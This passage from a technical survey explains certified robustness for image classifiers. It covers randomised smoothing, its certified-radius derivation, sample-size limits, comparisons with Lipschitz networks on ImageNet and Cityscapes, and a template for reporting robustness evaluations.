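The stability theorem did not prevent these failures. It guarantees that the output stays within any chosen tolerance if the input change is small enough, but it gives no radius to compare with an attack. The proof also relies on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each moment, and perturbations can grow even when those eigenvalues indicate stability if the Jacobian changes along the path.

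Gradient masking explains the 59.15% much better than natural robustness does, given Huang and colleagues' results, the shared solver, the impossible MNIST figures and the Boundary Attack result. Huang and colleagues did not test Chu and colleagues' networks, and they ran CW and SPSA only on SONet, SOBlock and the TRADES networks, so their results do not directly refute the figure.

### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate

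Randomised smoothing obtains a small Lipschitz constant without constraining the network's weights. It replaces the network with a classifier that predicts the class the network most often predicts for noisy copies of the input. Let p_A be the probability that the original network predicts class A when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every input value, and let Φ be the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹(p_A) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

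A simple case shows where 1/σ comes from. Suppose the original network predicts A whenever the first input value t is positive. At a point with t > 0, the noisy value stays positive with probability p_A = Φ(t/σ), so Φ⁻¹(p_A) = t/σ, which changes at a rate of 1/σ as t changes. For any other network, Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes at most this fast, however steep the network is.

If B is the most likely rival class, the difference Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) shrinks at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing the difference by that rate gives

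certified radius = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, the radius is at least σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the simple case, this equals t, the exact distance to the boundary.

The probabilities are unknown, so the certifier estimates them from samples and uses a lower confidence limit for p_A. The next table shows what a radius of 1 requires. The last column applies when all 10,000 samples agree and the failure probability is 0.1%. Delattre and colleagues used this sample size and failure probability.

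| Noise σ | p_A needed for a radius of 1 | Largest radius with 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.997% | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 1.6 |
| 1.0 | 84.1% | 3.2 |

With σ = 0.25, 10,000 samples are too few to certify a radius of 1, even if every vote is for the same class. More noise lowers the share of votes needed for that radius but makes the images harder to recognise. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to an ImageNet image typically has a length of about 194, compared with the certified radius of 1.

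Using the runner-up class's probability as well as the top class's can give a larger certified radius, but then several confidence limits must hold at once. A simple correction divides the permitted failure probability by the number of classes, which makes the limits much looser when there are 1,000 classes. Delattre and colleagues instead grouped unlikely classes, which usually left only three to five groups.

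The certificate applies only to the averaged classifier, so a naturally trained ResNet-110 used without the noise and the vote remains as vulnerable as before. The ordering of the three accuracies holds only if the attack also targets the averaged classifier. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge that they did not attack it directly when they compared certified accuracy with accuracy under PGD. They also plotted larger radii based on estimated local Lipschitz constants, but describe these as approximations, not guarantees.

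On ImageNet at ε = 1, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. Smoothing therefore leads LipNeXt by less than it led LiResNet. Hu and colleagues add that smoothing needs many runs for each image, so most of its evaluations have used 1,000 images or fewer. With 500 images, a certified accuracy of 22.4% would have a sampling error of nearly 4 points either way, compared with about 0.4 points with all 50,000 validation images.

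Massena and colleagues compared a Lipschitz network with smoothing on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. At ε = 0.1, their Lipschitz network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.80% and took about 0.1 seconds per image. Smoothing an unconstrained network gave 83.13% but took 62 seconds per image. At ε = 0.17, the Lipschitz network reached 77.34% and smoothing reached 84.84%, taking 63 seconds. The smoothing results cover only 100 images. In a separate test on pet photographs, they applied both certificates to the same Lipschitz network, and smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to do better than the Lipschitz certificate. Smoothing therefore suits applications that have time for many runs and can accept a small failure probability.

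### A template for reporting an evaluation

A report should give enough detail for someone else to repeat both measurements and find the undecided images. The last column describes an invented CIFAR-10 network.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Architecture, weights, extra training data, and any noise or voting at test time | 1-Lipschitz residual network, no extra data, no noise |
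| Test images | Number and selection, the same for both measurements | All 10,000 test images |
| Perturbations | Norm, radius, pixel scale and permitted pixel range | ℓ2, 36/255, values from 0 to 1 |
| Clean accuracy | Share correct without an attack | 81.0% |
| CRA | Share correct with a certified radius of at least ε | 69.0% |
| Certificate | Local or global bound, method for the norms, treatment of rounding, and failure probability if any | Global product bound, Gram iteration, rounding error included, deterministic |
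| Accuracy under attack | Share still correct after every attack | 73.5% |
| Attacks | Names, losses, steps, step sizes, restarts and adaptations to the defence | AutoAttack, then PGD on the margin with 1,000 steps and 10 restarts |
| Masking checks | Effect of more steps, larger radii and attacks without gradients | No further loss from 100 to 1,000 steps, 0% accuracy at very large radii, Square weaker than PGD |
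| Undecided images | Accuracy under attack minus CRA | 4.5% |
| Contradictions | Certified images with an adversarial input inside the certified radius | None |
| Other radii | CRA and accuracy under attack as curves over ε | Both curves from 0 to 1 |
| Computation | Time for the bound, for each certificate and for the attacks | 5 minutes, 1 millisecond per image, 6 hours |
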